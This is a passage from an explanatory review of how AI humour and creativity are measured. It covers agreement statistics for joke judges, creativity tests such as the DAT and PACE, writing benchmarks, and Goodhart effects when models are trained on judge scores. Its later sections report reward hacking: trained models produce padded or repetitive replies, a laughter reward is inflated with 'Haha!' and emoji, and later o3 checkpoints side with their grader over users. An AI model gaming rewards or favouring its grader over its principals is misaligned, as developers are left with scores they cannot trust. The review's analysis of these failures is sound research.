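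α = 1 − 0.50 / 0.89 = 0.44

when it should give about 0. Unless Ajayi and Mitra corrected for this, their human alpha of 0.42 is roughly what guessing would produce. With labels of A and B, the same figure would mean that people agreed on about 71% of pairs. The raw percentage would settle which is closer to the truth.

An earlier check by the same researchers, in *HumorGen* (2026), also found an alpha of about 0.41. But the three people agreed on only 31.7% of 60 pairs, and the judge matched their consensus on 58.3%. If agreement means that all three chose the same joke, random guessing would have produced 25%.

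The problem doesn't seem to affect the comparison of the two judges, Llama and Qwen, over the whole tournament. They agreed on 82.9% of contests, and their alpha of 0.66 is what the formula gives for two labels at that rate of agreement. HumorRank therefore provides good evidence that its judges agree with each other, but much weaker evidence that they agree with people.

### The best accuracy a judge can reach

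When people disagree about a joke, no judge can match all of them. Suppose a test scores a judge by whether it predicts the choice of one randomly selected person. The best strategy is always to pick the joke that most people prefer, and it will still be wrong about everybody in the minority. If every pair of jokes divides people in the same proportion, and two people agree with probability A, then

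highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If two people agree 70% of the time, a judge's accuracy is limited to about 82% when all pairs are equally divisive, and the limit can be lower when some pairs are more divisive than others. For example, if everybody agrees on 40% of the pairs and opinion is evenly split on the rest, two people still agree 70% of the time, but even the best judge will be right only 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be the best possible or well below it, depending on how opinions are divided.

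The limit rises when the correct answer comes from more people. In the evenly divided case, a judge that can predict one person's choice 82% of the time can predict the majority choice of three 91% of the time. With hundreds of ratings for each joke, the limit approaches 100% if the audience has a preference.

The public's rankings of *New Yorker* captions combine large numbers of ratings, and the gap between a top-ten caption and one near 1,000th place is wide. Disagreement among the public therefore probably doesn't explain why the fine-tuned GPT-4o stopped at 82%, and a better judge should be able to score higher. The experts' average of 78% isn't a limit either, because each expert judges by one person's taste. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority vote of the five experts, accuracy rose to 84%.

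### Noise or taste

Low agreement about which joke is funnier can come from differences in taste or from noise. If half of an audience always prefers puns and the other half always prefers satire, two people picked at random will agree about half the time when choosing between a pun and a piece of satire, the same as if everyone were guessing. Repeating the test a week later can distinguish taste from noise. In this audience, each person would make the same choice again, and a judge that knew which group a person belonged to could predict every choice. If choices instead changed from week to week for no particular reason, the disagreement would be noise, and knowing the people wouldn't help the judge predict their choices.

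Hessel and colleagues found signs that the public and the editors have different tastes. Their human testers picked the public's favourite 84% of the time but the editors' finalist only 65% of the time. Which model scored higher also depended on whose choices were used. GPT-4 beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 on the public's favourites, 73% to 65%, but was slightly behind on the editors' finalists, 68% to 70%. Noise could explain part of this, since the choices of a few editors are less stable than those of thousands of people.

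In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) trained the same kind of preference model on three sets of human judgements: votes on Reddit, judgements by paid raters, and votes from Humor Arena, a website where people compare jokes by language models. The table shows how often each preference model picked the joke that people had preferred.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
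|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model performed very well on its own data but was close to useless elsewhere. Noise in the paid raters' choices can't fully explain this, because the model trained on those choices predicted them 64% of the time. The Reddit model must have learned something specific to Reddit. That might be the community's taste or something unrelated to humour, since a joke's votes also depend on when somebody posts it and how many people see it.

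The model trained on paid raters did better on Reddit than on its own data. The two groups must share some preferences, and the paid raters' choices must have been harder to predict, either because they were less consistent or the jokes were more evenly matched. The three sets also contain different jokes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the audience. A better test would show the same jokes to several groups and ask each group twice. If people repeat their earlier choices and agree more with their own group than with others, the groups have different tastes.

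Telling a model about its audience has worked less well than training it on that audience's choices. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge captions as each of nine people, including a lawyer, a literature student and the contest's founder. The best persona raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, or only six more correct answers in 200.

Tikhonov and Ivanov developed their preference models for SemEval's *MWAHAHA*, a 2026 competition for programs that write jokes. Members of the public compared the jokes online, and the pair's system won in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish. Because the voters and rival systems differed between languages, its higher rating in Spanish (1091) than in English (1041) doesn't mean its Spanish jokes were funnier.

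The system had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 generate 50 candidate jokes for each prompt, removed near-duplicates and used the preference model to choose one. Its result therefore depends on two of the four abilities, production and prediction. Someone who asks one of those models for a single joke doesn't get this selection and will probably find the joke less funny.

### Hearing the same joke again

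All these methods rate jokes one or two at a time, so they can't detect repetition. Tikhonov and Ivanov recount that when Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes in 2023, more than 90% of the 1,008 they collected were repeats of the same 25. If 90% of a model's jokes come from a list of 25 and each request is independent, someone who asks for ten jokes has about an 80% chance or higher of getting a repeat. Each of the 25 could still be a good joke, and a rater who saw it only once would then score it highly.

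Accounting for repetition can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A has only one joke, which people rate 4.5 out of 5 when they first hear it, and model B has many jokes, with an average rating of 3.5. A test that gives each joke to a new rater will put A ahead, by 4.5 to 3.5. But if one person hears ten jokes from each model, and a repeated joke scores zero, A's total is 4.5 and B's is 35.

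The 2023 figure shouldn't be applied to current models, which may repeat themselves much less. But a test's design can also hide repetition. MWAHAHA gave each program a context, such as a news headline, so that it couldn't recite a memorised joke. This makes exact repeats unlikely, but a program could still use one formula throughout, such as ending every joke with a remark from a bored cat.

HumorRank's judge compares two models' jokes about one prompt and never sees several jokes by the same model together. A model could therefore use the same setup for all 300 headlines without losing points, though a person reading the jokes in a row would soon notice. Ajayi and Mitra say that different models' jokes about a prompt often share similar setups and wording, and they give this as one reason for not asking people to rank the whole tournament. To measure repetition, researchers could show each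 rater a batch of jokes from one model and ask how funny the last few are.

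## Do creativity tests measure creative skill?

By psychologists' standard definition, a creative idea is both novel and appropriate to its purpose, much as a joke has to be unexpected and still make sense. If somebody asks for a use for a brick, "building a wall" is appropriate but common, "Tuesday" is novel but isn't a use, and "heating it in the oven to warm a bed" is arguably both novel and appropriate.

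Divergent thinking is mainly about novelty. Creative mastery, the skill of carrying out creative work well, requires much more. A novelist, for example, has to choose one idea and sustain it for 300 pages. Tests of mastery often go by other names, such as "creative writing". *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists an increase in "creative quality". That label could cover novelty, mastery or both, and readers need to know how the developer scored it to tell which.

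### Ten unrelated nouns

In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which psychologists introduced in 2021 to test people, the test-taker tries to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program looks up each noun's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

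DAT score = 100 × average, over pairs of nouns, of (1 − cosine similarity)

In an invented example, somebody answers "cat", "dog" and "treaty", and the similarities are 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and treaty, and 0.15 for dog and treaty. The score is 100 × (0.20 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3, or 65. Replacing "dog" with "volcano", which has a similarity of 0.05 to each of the other two words, raises the score to 93. The real test usually scores the first seven valid nouns, which form 21 pairs.

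Even in people, the evidence that the DAT measures creativity is indirect. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Test, which asks for unusual uses of a common object. Scores on that test correlate at only about 0.2 with people's reports of their own creative achievements.

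A computer can do very well on the Divergent Association Task (DAT) by mechanically searching for words with distant meanings. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a program that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever word is farthest, on average, from those already chosen. It scored 94.1, while 55 language models averaged 81.1 and people averaged 78.4.

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) compared leading models' DAT scores with those of two baselines they consider uncreative. The first baseline picks ten nouns at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models beat it at any randomness setting. For the second, the researchers asked the same models to maximise their DAT score, and most families scored higher than they had with the ordinary instructions.

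The random baseline is stronger evidence against the DAT than a model that tries to maximise its score. Such a model isn't obviously uncreative, since it may be using the same ability with a clearer idea of the goal. But even the random baseline doesn't show that the DAT is useless for comparing models. Somebody could cheat in an eye test by memorising the chart, and the chart would still rank the people who tried to read it. The DAT's usefulness for comparing models depends on whether those with higher scores also do better at other creative work.

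### Adding a cue or a chain

Nakajima and colleagues designed a conditional version of the DAT to bring in appropriateness. The model has to name ten words that differ from each other but are all associated with a cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The program calculates novelty in the same way as the DAT score, and adds a second measure:

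appropriateness = 100 × average, over words, of (1 + cosine similarity to the cue)

A model's novelty counts only if its appropriateness, averaged over 539 cues, is significantly higher than that of random words. This rule stops the random baseline from winning, but it is easy to meet. Every model met it, so the ranking depended on novelty alone.

Smaller and cheaper models generally scored higher than more advanced ones. Nakajima and colleagues hypothesise that training may make models' answers more appropriate and less creative. The scoring could also explain the result, because words that stay close to a cue tend to be close to each other. When Schapiro and colleagues ran the conditional test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-5.4 on novelty (72.7 to 68.6) but lower on appropriateness (132.9 to 143.7). Nakajima and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, which lets readers see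 this trade-off.

Qiu and Hu (2025), in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, proposed a different test, called PACE. The model starts from a seed word and writes a chain of 20 words, each associated only with the word before it. A chain from "rock" might run through "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand" and "hourglass" to "time". The score rises as the chain moves away from where it has been:

chain score = average, over words after the first, of the average distance to all earlier words

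A model's final score is the average over three chains for each of 110 seeds. Across 30 models, the PACE ranking correlated at 0.74 with the ranking from users' votes on creative writing in Chatbot Arena, and at 0.66 with the Arena's overall ranking, so general ability could explain much of its agreement with the creative writing votes. Professional actors scored higher than ordinary adults on the same kind of measure, which suggests that it has some connection with creative work. But the formula doesn't measure whether each word relates to the one before it, so a chain of random words would also score well.

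### Predicting creative work

Schapiro and colleagues checked whether these tests predict four outcomes. The first is creative writing, measured by Chatbot Arena votes and by two benchmarks, EQ-Bench and one by the developer Lech Mazur, in which judge models score the stories. The second is output diversity, or how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same open-ended question repeatedly. The third is combinatorial creativity, which means inventing useful analogies and blends of unrelated things, and the fourth is scientific ideation, which means proposing research ideas from a keyword.

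The researchers included the Remote Associates Test, an older test that asks for one word to link three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Because stronger models do better at most tasks, the team also calculated what it calls specificity:

specificity = correlation between test score and (benchmark score − score predicted from MMLU-Pro)

MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. In the table, each plain correlation is followed by the specificity in brackets.

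| Outcome and benchmark | DAT | Conditional DAT | PACE | Remote Associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, Chatbot Arena | 0.49 (0.39) | 0.00 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.41) | 0.62 (0.15) |
| Writing, EQ-Bench | 0.76 (0.53) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.71 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.08) |
| Writing, Mazur | 0.61 (0.68) | 0.29 (0.39) | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.51 (0.28) |
| Diversity, Hivemind | 0.30 (−0.01) | 0.25 (0.31) | −0.05 (0.07) | −0.24 (−0.12) |
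| Diversity, NoveltyBench | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.25) | 0.10 (0.17) | −0.02 (−0.01) |
| Combinatorial, Kombine | 0.69 (0.32) | −0.06 (−0.26) | 0.70 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.14) |
| Scientific, LiveIdeaBench | 0.23 (0.20) | 0.05 (−0.04) | 0.44 (0.28) | 0.23 (0.07) |

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) was the only test that still correlated significantly with all three writing benchmarks after adjusting for general ability. The Remote Associates Test mostly measured general ability, since its correlations with writing nearly disappeared after the same adjustment. The conditional DAT predicted none of the outcomes, although it is better grounded in the definition of creativity.

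A good test can still have a low specificity. Chatbot Arena's writing scores correlate at 0.87 with MMLU-Pro, so even a test that reproduced them perfectly would have a specificity of only √(1 − 0.87²), or 0.49. The DAT's 0.39 is about 80% of that.

However, the DAT figures are averages over three sets of word vectors. With GloVe, the set that the standard test uses, specificity was significant only for Mazur's benchmark. The DAT also predicted EQ-Bench, which Claude judges, better than it predicted people's votes. The DAT's link with writing shows that it measures more than randomness, but models that are good at naming distant nouns may simply have large vocabularies that they also use in stories.

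### The same quasar every time

None of the tests significantly predicted output diversity. About 25 models may be too small a sample to reveal a modest link, but a model can score high on a test and still repeat the same words across lists. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, 91.7, and used "quasar" in 39 of 40 lists, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "justice" in all 40.

Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions had a higher average DAT score (81.4 against 77.4), but across 40 lists they used an average of 97 different words, compared with 296 for the base models. Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words after tuning, yet its score went up. The essay *creative benchmark* criticises existing AI benchmarks for not penalising this kind of repetition, known as mode collapse.

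Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, tried to measure variety directly. At each step of a story or solution, the model writes ten possible next steps, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. If p is a group's share of the total probability,

semantic entropy = −(sum, over groups, of p × log p)

Rewording an idea doesn't raise the entropy score. Ten paraphrases of one idea score 0, while ten different, equally likely ideas score log 10, or about 2.30.

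To validate semantic entropy, three people compared models' answers to 50 practical puzzles and chose the model with the broader range of ideas. Semantic entropy matched the majority's choice with a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.49 for a simpler measure based on vector distance and at most 0.37 for measures of repeated wording. The gain over vector distance is small for a sample of 50. The 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19 on semantic entropy, so close to the maximum that it could hardly separate them. Vicuna 7B, a small early chatbot, tied for the top score, but its feasibility score was 0.20 out of 1, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4o.

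Those feasibility scores come from the other half of the framework, in which several AI agents discuss whether an answer serves its purpose. For 50 puzzle solutions, the agents' verdicts matched the majority of human annotators 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% to 84.7% for individual annotators. For 50 stories, the agents matched the majority 83.0% of the time and individual annotators 74.7% to 87.0%. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own verdict counted towards the majority.

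This is good evidence for the puzzles, where an answer should be feasible, safe and effective. The criteria for stories were coherence, realism and a complete plot, which many dull stories also have. Tan and colleagues did no human check for research ideas, the third kind of task, because the annotators would have needed specialist knowledge.

### Metrics for finished work

Word lists are a long way from finished work. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested four metrics that score whole texts:

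- the Creativity Index, or the share of a text's words that appear in phrases not found in a large collection of web text
- perplexity, or how unexpected the text is to a language model
- syntactic templates, or how often texts use common grammatical patterns, where a lower figure suggests more creativity
- a judge model with a scoring guide

The researchers applied each metric to a more creative and a less creative set of texts in three domains. The more creative set comes first in each column.

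| Metric | Plots by people / by models | Unconventional / conventional solutions | Accepted / rejected research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 / 7.4 | 14.0 / 14.1 | 8.6 / 8.5 |
| Texts with a common template | 77% / 97% | 39% / 32% | 55% / 63% |
| Judge model | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No metric worked on every kind of text. The Creativity Index distinguished more creative plots from less creative ones, but it failed on solutions and papers, probably because a new idea can be expressed in ordinary phrases. The template measure rated less creative solutions as more creative, and perplexity barely differed between more and less creative texts of any kind. The judge model did best overall but could not distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones.

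The labels are also questionable. Lu and colleagues labelled every human-written plot creative and every model-written plot uncreative, so a metric could score well by detecting AI prose. When annotators compared 30 pairs from each dataset, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time.

The Creativity Index also depends on the minimum phrase length it uses. In one collection of web text, people's plots scored 0.48 and models' plots 0.26 when the minimum was five words. Averaging over minimums from five to 11 words narrowed the gap, with people's plots scoring 0.87 and models' 0.78.

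Lu and colleagues conclude that the judge was only marginally better than guessing. When they required at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, it accepted three of the 150 human plots and none of the models', for an accuracy of 51%. That result is largely due to the strict threshold. If the scores behind the table's averages are roughly normally distributed, a random human plot would outscore a random model plot about 76% of the time. Like the judges of Oogiri jokes, the judge may be better at comparisons than at absolute verdicts. Asking it whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" also produced contradictory verdicts in about 20% of cases.

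### Do scores in different domains move together?

If creativity were one general ability, a model that did well on one kind of creative task should tend to do well on others. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking, creative writing, and finding new solutions to maths and coding problems. It classified its 17 metrics as measures of quality, novelty or diversity.

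Metrics for the same task usually agreed, but metrics from different domains correlated much more weakly. Measures of novelty agreed least. For example, scores for surprise in short stories correlated at −0.25 with scores for finding coding solutions that differed from existing ones. Hou and colleagues explain that novelty is always judged by comparison. A phrase can be new compared with text on the web, and a proof can be new compared with known proofs, but there is no reason for one model to be good at both.

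The published averages for the three domains do correlate with one another, at 0.62 to 0.68 across the 17 models, but most of this comes from the gap between the large models that companies host and the smaller open ones. Among the ten open models, divergent thinking correlates at 0.15 with creative writing and 0.07 with maths and coding, while writing correlates at −0.43 with maths and coding. Ten models are too few for precise figures, but these correlations provide no evidence of a general creative ability separate from a model's overall strength.

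The large models' advantage was also much smaller in divergent thinking than in the other domains. The open model Qwen2.5-72B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 in divergent thinking (0.736 to 0.722) but well below it in creative writing (0.385 to 0.518), so the divergent-thinking scores would be little help in choosing a model to write stories. These results are compatible with the DAT's link with writing benchmarks, because CreativityPrism combines the DAT with other divergent-thinking tests, and its writing score depends on unusual phrases as well as quality.

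### How benchmarks score stories

Creative-writing benchmarks come closer to measuring mastery because the model must write a finished piece. EQ-Bench uses 32 prompts that test areas such as humour, romance and unusual perspectives. According to Schapiro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet compares two models' responses on nine criteria, and the benchmark converts the results into Elo ratings, with measures to reduce known biases such as a preference for longer responses.

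Mazur's benchmark gives each model a set of characters, objects and motivations to work into a short story. In the version Schapiro and colleagues used, several judge models answered about 18 questions on how well the story included these elements and how good it was overall. A model could therefore gain points by following instructions. Mazur has since replaced the ratings with pairwise comparisons.

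Claude's judgements on EQ-Bench resemble the public's. Across the 35 models with both scores in the study by Schapiro and colleagues, EQ-Bench ratings correlate at about 0.85 with Chatbot Arena's writing ratings. General ability explains part of this, as both sets of ratings also correlate with MMLU-Pro scores, EQ-Bench's at 0.77 and the Arena's at 0.87. If general ability were all they had in common, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.77 × 0.87, or 0.67. They must share something else, which could be good writing or a style that both Claude and the voters like.

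Some prompts call for more precision than a judge can be expected to provide. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) prompts Claude Opus 4.1 to score stories from 0 to 100, precisely enough that differences of one or two points are meaningful. Scoring the same story several times would show whether they are. Lu and colleagues found that their own judge gave consistent results across three runs only 40% of the time.

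A prompt's wording can also build in a view of good writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a score of 3 for any text that is ambiguous or too short to judge. A deliberately ambiguous poem could therefore get the same score as a mediocre one.

### Do expert writers agree with the judges?

The best evidence here on expert opinion comes from CreativityPrism, which includes five criteria from the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. Three concern originality in theme, thought and form, and the other two concern the range of perspectives and voices and the quality of the ending. Experts had already assessed stories on these criteria, so Hou and colleagues could compare the experts' assessments with those of a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B.

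The comparison leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining experts as well as the omitted expert did, within a margin of error. The judge passes if it does so for more than half of the experts, and Qwen passed on all five criteria.

A judge that passes could stand in for one expert, but it isn't necessarily right nearly all the time. Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.40 for originality of thought to 0.66 for originality of theme. If yes and no are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two experts agree on 70% of stories, so a judge could pass while disagreeing with each expert on about 30% of them.

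The five passes also don't show how often judges and experts agree about fiction in general, because Hou and colleagues left out criteria on which the experts agreed too little or the judge failed. They don't validate EQ-Bench either, because it uses a different judge and combines its criteria into one rating. A more direct check of EQ-Bench would have professional writers compare the same pairs of stories as its judge, without knowing which models wrote them, and test whether their choices rank the models in the same order.

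## What happens when a model is trained to raise its humour or creativity score?

A judge that ranks finished jokes or stories fairly well can fail once a developer uses its scores as a training reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Training shifts a model towards whatever raises the score, which may be better writing or may be some feature that went with good writing only in the judge's training data.

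Suppose a judge learns from professional comedians' jokes. The absurd jokes in this set also made sense, and audiences preferred them to the plainer ones, so the judge learns to give absurd jokes 4 out of 5 and plain ones 3. A developer then uses the judge to train a model. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Kind of joke | People's rating | Judge's rating | Share before training | Share after training |
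|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 70% | 5% |
| Absurd but makes sense | 4 | 4 | 20% | 15% |
| Absurd and makes no sense | 1 | 4 | 10% | 80% |

The judge's average rating rises from 3.30 to 3.95, while people's average falls from 3.00 to 1.55. The judge rewards nonsense as highly as a good absurd joke, and nonsense is easier to write, so the model writes nonsense. Real language-model judges have a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave high marks to irrelevant Oogiri replies.

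In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), researchers trained models to continue conversations, with a small Qwen model as the judge. Some replies became extremely long, some repeated earlier lines word for word, and some offered several alternatives in brackets. A reward based on length led to other tricks. The tricks worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

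A model may also learn to please its grader in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught these versions that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader.

### Paying for laughter

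Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, trained a Qwen model with 30 billion weights to be good-humoured in conversations about office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet. A second language model continued the conversation as another participant, and the humour score rose with the probability that its reply would begin with laughter.

Larson then tried to cheat this reward. Adding "Haha!" to the trained model's line typically made laughter about 580 times as probable, whatever the line said. Deleting laughter from that model's lines before scoring wasn't enough, because laughter from its conversation partner raised the score too. Deleting it from both speakers' lines stopped most of the cheating, but "xD" and three emoji still raised the score.

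An alternative reward for surprise did no better. It accepted 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled, and 12 of 50 witty ones. A fluency check rejected the shuffled replies but also some of the witty ones, so Larson used neither.

The trained model didn't discover these tricks by itself, but its results show another way to misread a score. Larson's overall score for a conversation was

score = share of replies on topic × (1 − repetition) × (1 + 0.5 × humour)

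with a score of zero if any reply broke the formatting rules. After the final training run, the average over 1,000 test conversations was 0.090 higher than the original model's. Humour was only 0.009 higher, short of Larson's target of 0.015, and can account for only about 0.005 of the total gain. Much of the rest came from conversations that no longer scored zero, which fell from 184 to 110. Anyone who called the overall figure a humour score would have been reporting mainly tidier conversation.

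### The HumorGen method

*HumorGen* (April 2026) describes how Ajayi and Mitra trained the small joke-writing model that later did well in HumorRank. For each of 1,200 prompts, two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, wrote jokes in the style of six comic characters, including a cynic, an absurdist and a neurotic. Llama 3.3 70B compared each prompt's 24 jokes in pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on the ten highest-rated jokes per prompt, 12,000 in all.

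This selection made the training data reflect Llama's preferences. Each character wrote a sixth of the candidates, but the neurotic wrote 24% of the chosen jokes and the "wordsmith", who specialised in puns, wrote only 9%. If people rate puns more highly than Llama does, the model was trained on too few of them.

On 400 new prompts, with Llama as the judge, fine-tuning raised the model's rating from 643 to 1128. That 485-point lead implies Llama would pick the fine-tuned model's joke over the original's 94% of the time. Llama had also chosen the training jokes, so the researchers repeated the test with Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge and found a lead of 430 points, or a 92% win rate. The gain therefore isn't specific to Llama's judgments, although the two judges may have some preferences in common.

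Further training, by preference tuning on 6,000 pairs of jokes, left the model's rating almost unchanged at 1124. Teaching the model to reason before joking usually lowered its rating, apparently because it began to explain its jokes.

Fine-tuning on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli cut the model's rating by about 430 points. Ajayi and Mitra think this happened because stand-up jokes depend on live delivery. The judge may also underrate jokes written by people, as two of the Oogiri judges did.

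### What a 58.3% match can establish

In the human check, Llama chose the same joke as the majority of three people in 35 of 60 pairs, or 58.3%. The researchers call this well above chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 70%, and random guessing would match the majority in at least 35 pairs about 12% of the time. Llama also matched only 52.4% of the individual votes. Together, these figures imply that it agreed with people on only about half of the 19 pairs where all three chose the same joke.

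The judge's error rate limits what its verdicts can establish. In the worst case, every error favours the new model, so

people's win rate for the new model ≥ judge's win rate − judge's error rate

With an error rate of 41.7%, the judge would have to prefer the new model's jokes more than 91.7% of the time, a lead of about 417 points, to guarantee that people prefer them more than half the time. HumorGen's 94% just clears that threshold and guarantees a human win rate of about 52%. If Llama's true accuracy is 46%, the bottom of the confidence interval, even a 100% win rate would not be enough.

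The worst case is probably too pessimistic for this comparison, because most of the 60 pairs compared jokes from two good joke-writing models, and Llama may be more accurate when one joke is clearly weak. The tuned model is probably funnier than the original, but only five of the pairs compared the two, which is too few to show by how much. Smaller leads are much less reliable. HumorGen led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 69 points on these prompts, equivalent to a 60% win rate, but trailed it on a set of news headlines with the same judge.

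### Choosing captions and writing them

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from Koç University in Istanbul that predicted readers' preferences between cartoon captions with 76.1% accuracy. The team included Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*. The Daily Cartoonist covered the work in December 2026 under the headline *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?*, but the model had learned to choose captions, not to write them.

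The team started with Qwen models that can read images. It first trained them on guides to caption writing and discussions by caption writers, then on worked examples of how to reason from what is odd in a cartoon to the caption that makes sense of it. In the last stage, the models answered multiple-choice questions about captions for this reward:

reward = accuracy + format + (perception + style, if the answer is correct)

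Each part had its own weight. Accuracy meant choosing the right caption, and format meant laying out the answer as instructed. A small judge model decided whether the reasoning mentioned the important things in the picture (perception) and whether it met caption writers' standards of style. Both of these judgements counted only when the model chose the right caption.

The table gives accuracy for the largest model, with 72 billion weights, alongside OpenAI's o3 and 21 graduate students from the research group.

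| Task | Before training | After training | o3 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one of five captions to the cartoon | 56% | 69% | 83% | 53% |
| Pick the crowd's favourite of two | 56% | 76% | 63% | 66% |
| Top-ten caption or one ranked around 1,000th | 54% | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| Caption ranked in the 30s or the low 300s | 50% | 51% | 55% | 52% |

The training clearly worked on the second task, where the 76.1% figure comes from, but o3 did better on the other three. On the last task, where both captions are fairly good, the trained model did no better than chance. Whether it beats people also depends on who it is compared with. The students answered only 15 questions per task, and Hessel and colleagues' testers had picked the public's favourite 84% of the time, though perhaps not on the same cartoons.

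The evidence on writing consists of three sample captions. For a cartoon of a fairy holding a plunger over somebody's bed, the trained model wrote "Sorry, I can't grant wishes—just unclog drains." Vural and colleagues consider such captions better structured than the original model's, but didn't have anybody rate them.

### Points from a word game

A developer can avoid rewarding a judge's taste by using a game with a score. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (May 2026) uses a simplified version of Codenames. One player sees which words on a board are targets and gives a one-word clue, such as "platform" for "chair", "altar" and "stage". The other player guesses the targets from the clue.

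reward = share of targets guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

A clue that leads to three of four targets and one of five other words earns 0.75 − 0.20, or 0.55. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 to give clues and to guess. Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed from the models' clues, so a clue counted as good if Gemini understood it.

This table shows some of the results before and after training.

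| Test | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, creativity rating | 2.50 → 2.50 | 2.86 → 2.93 | 3.37 → 3.35 |
| Remote Associates Test | 5.5% → 5.9% | 11.4% → 12.6% | 34.3% → 35.1% |
| Five-sentence stories, creativity rating | 2.28 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 2.67 | 2.67 → 2.86 |
| *New York Times* Connections puzzles solved | 11.5% → 11.7% | 29.9% → 27.6% | 50.8% → 47.2% |
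| AIME 2024, competition maths | 43% → 57% | 67% → 70% | 80% → 67% |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 41% → 47% | 53% → 55% | 61% → 59% |

The largest model improved on 20 of 23 creativity measures, including tests of metaphor, caption matching and practical problem-solving, but most of the gains were small. Its score for longer stories on EQ-Bench, for example, went from 48.2 to 48.8. Claude Opus 4.7 judged several of the tests, so the evaluation still relied partly on an AI's taste, which the word game had avoided in most of the training.

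After training, the largest model did worse at Connections, in which players sort 16 words into four groups, even though it resembles the training game. The model reasoned for longer and more often put one word in two groups. With reasoning switched off, it did equally well before and after training.

Reasoning improved in the smaller models but got worse in the largest. The AIME test has only 30 problems, so the largest model's drop from 80% to 67% means it solved four fewer. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on a different game, so the changes may come from this kind of reward training in general rather than from word association.

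### Better answers, less variety

Training can raise the rating of each answer while making answers more alike. In theory, standard preference training moves a model towards these probabilities:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(rating / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β controls how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose a model can produce three jokes, and β is 0.25.

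| Joke | Rating | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 40% | 90% |
| B | 3.5 | 30% | 9% |
| C | 3.0 | 30% | 1% |

The average rating rises from 3.55 to 3.94, but the chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 34% to 81%. The model now seldom tells joke B, which was nearly as good as joke A. Each answer is rated separately, so nothing in the reward favours keeping joke B.

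The word game used a different kind of reward, but it can also reduce variety. The researchers asked each model for 100 lists of ten unrelated nouns, as in the Divergent Association Task. After training, the number of different words in the smallest model's 1,000 answers fell from 201 to 101, and in the middle model's from 158 to 106. Yet the average distance between words within the smallest model's lists fell by only 2%, so a test that scored each list separately would have missed nearly all of the loss. The largest model's count rose from 259 to 283, so reward training doesn't always reduce variety.

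### Rewarding four qualities separately

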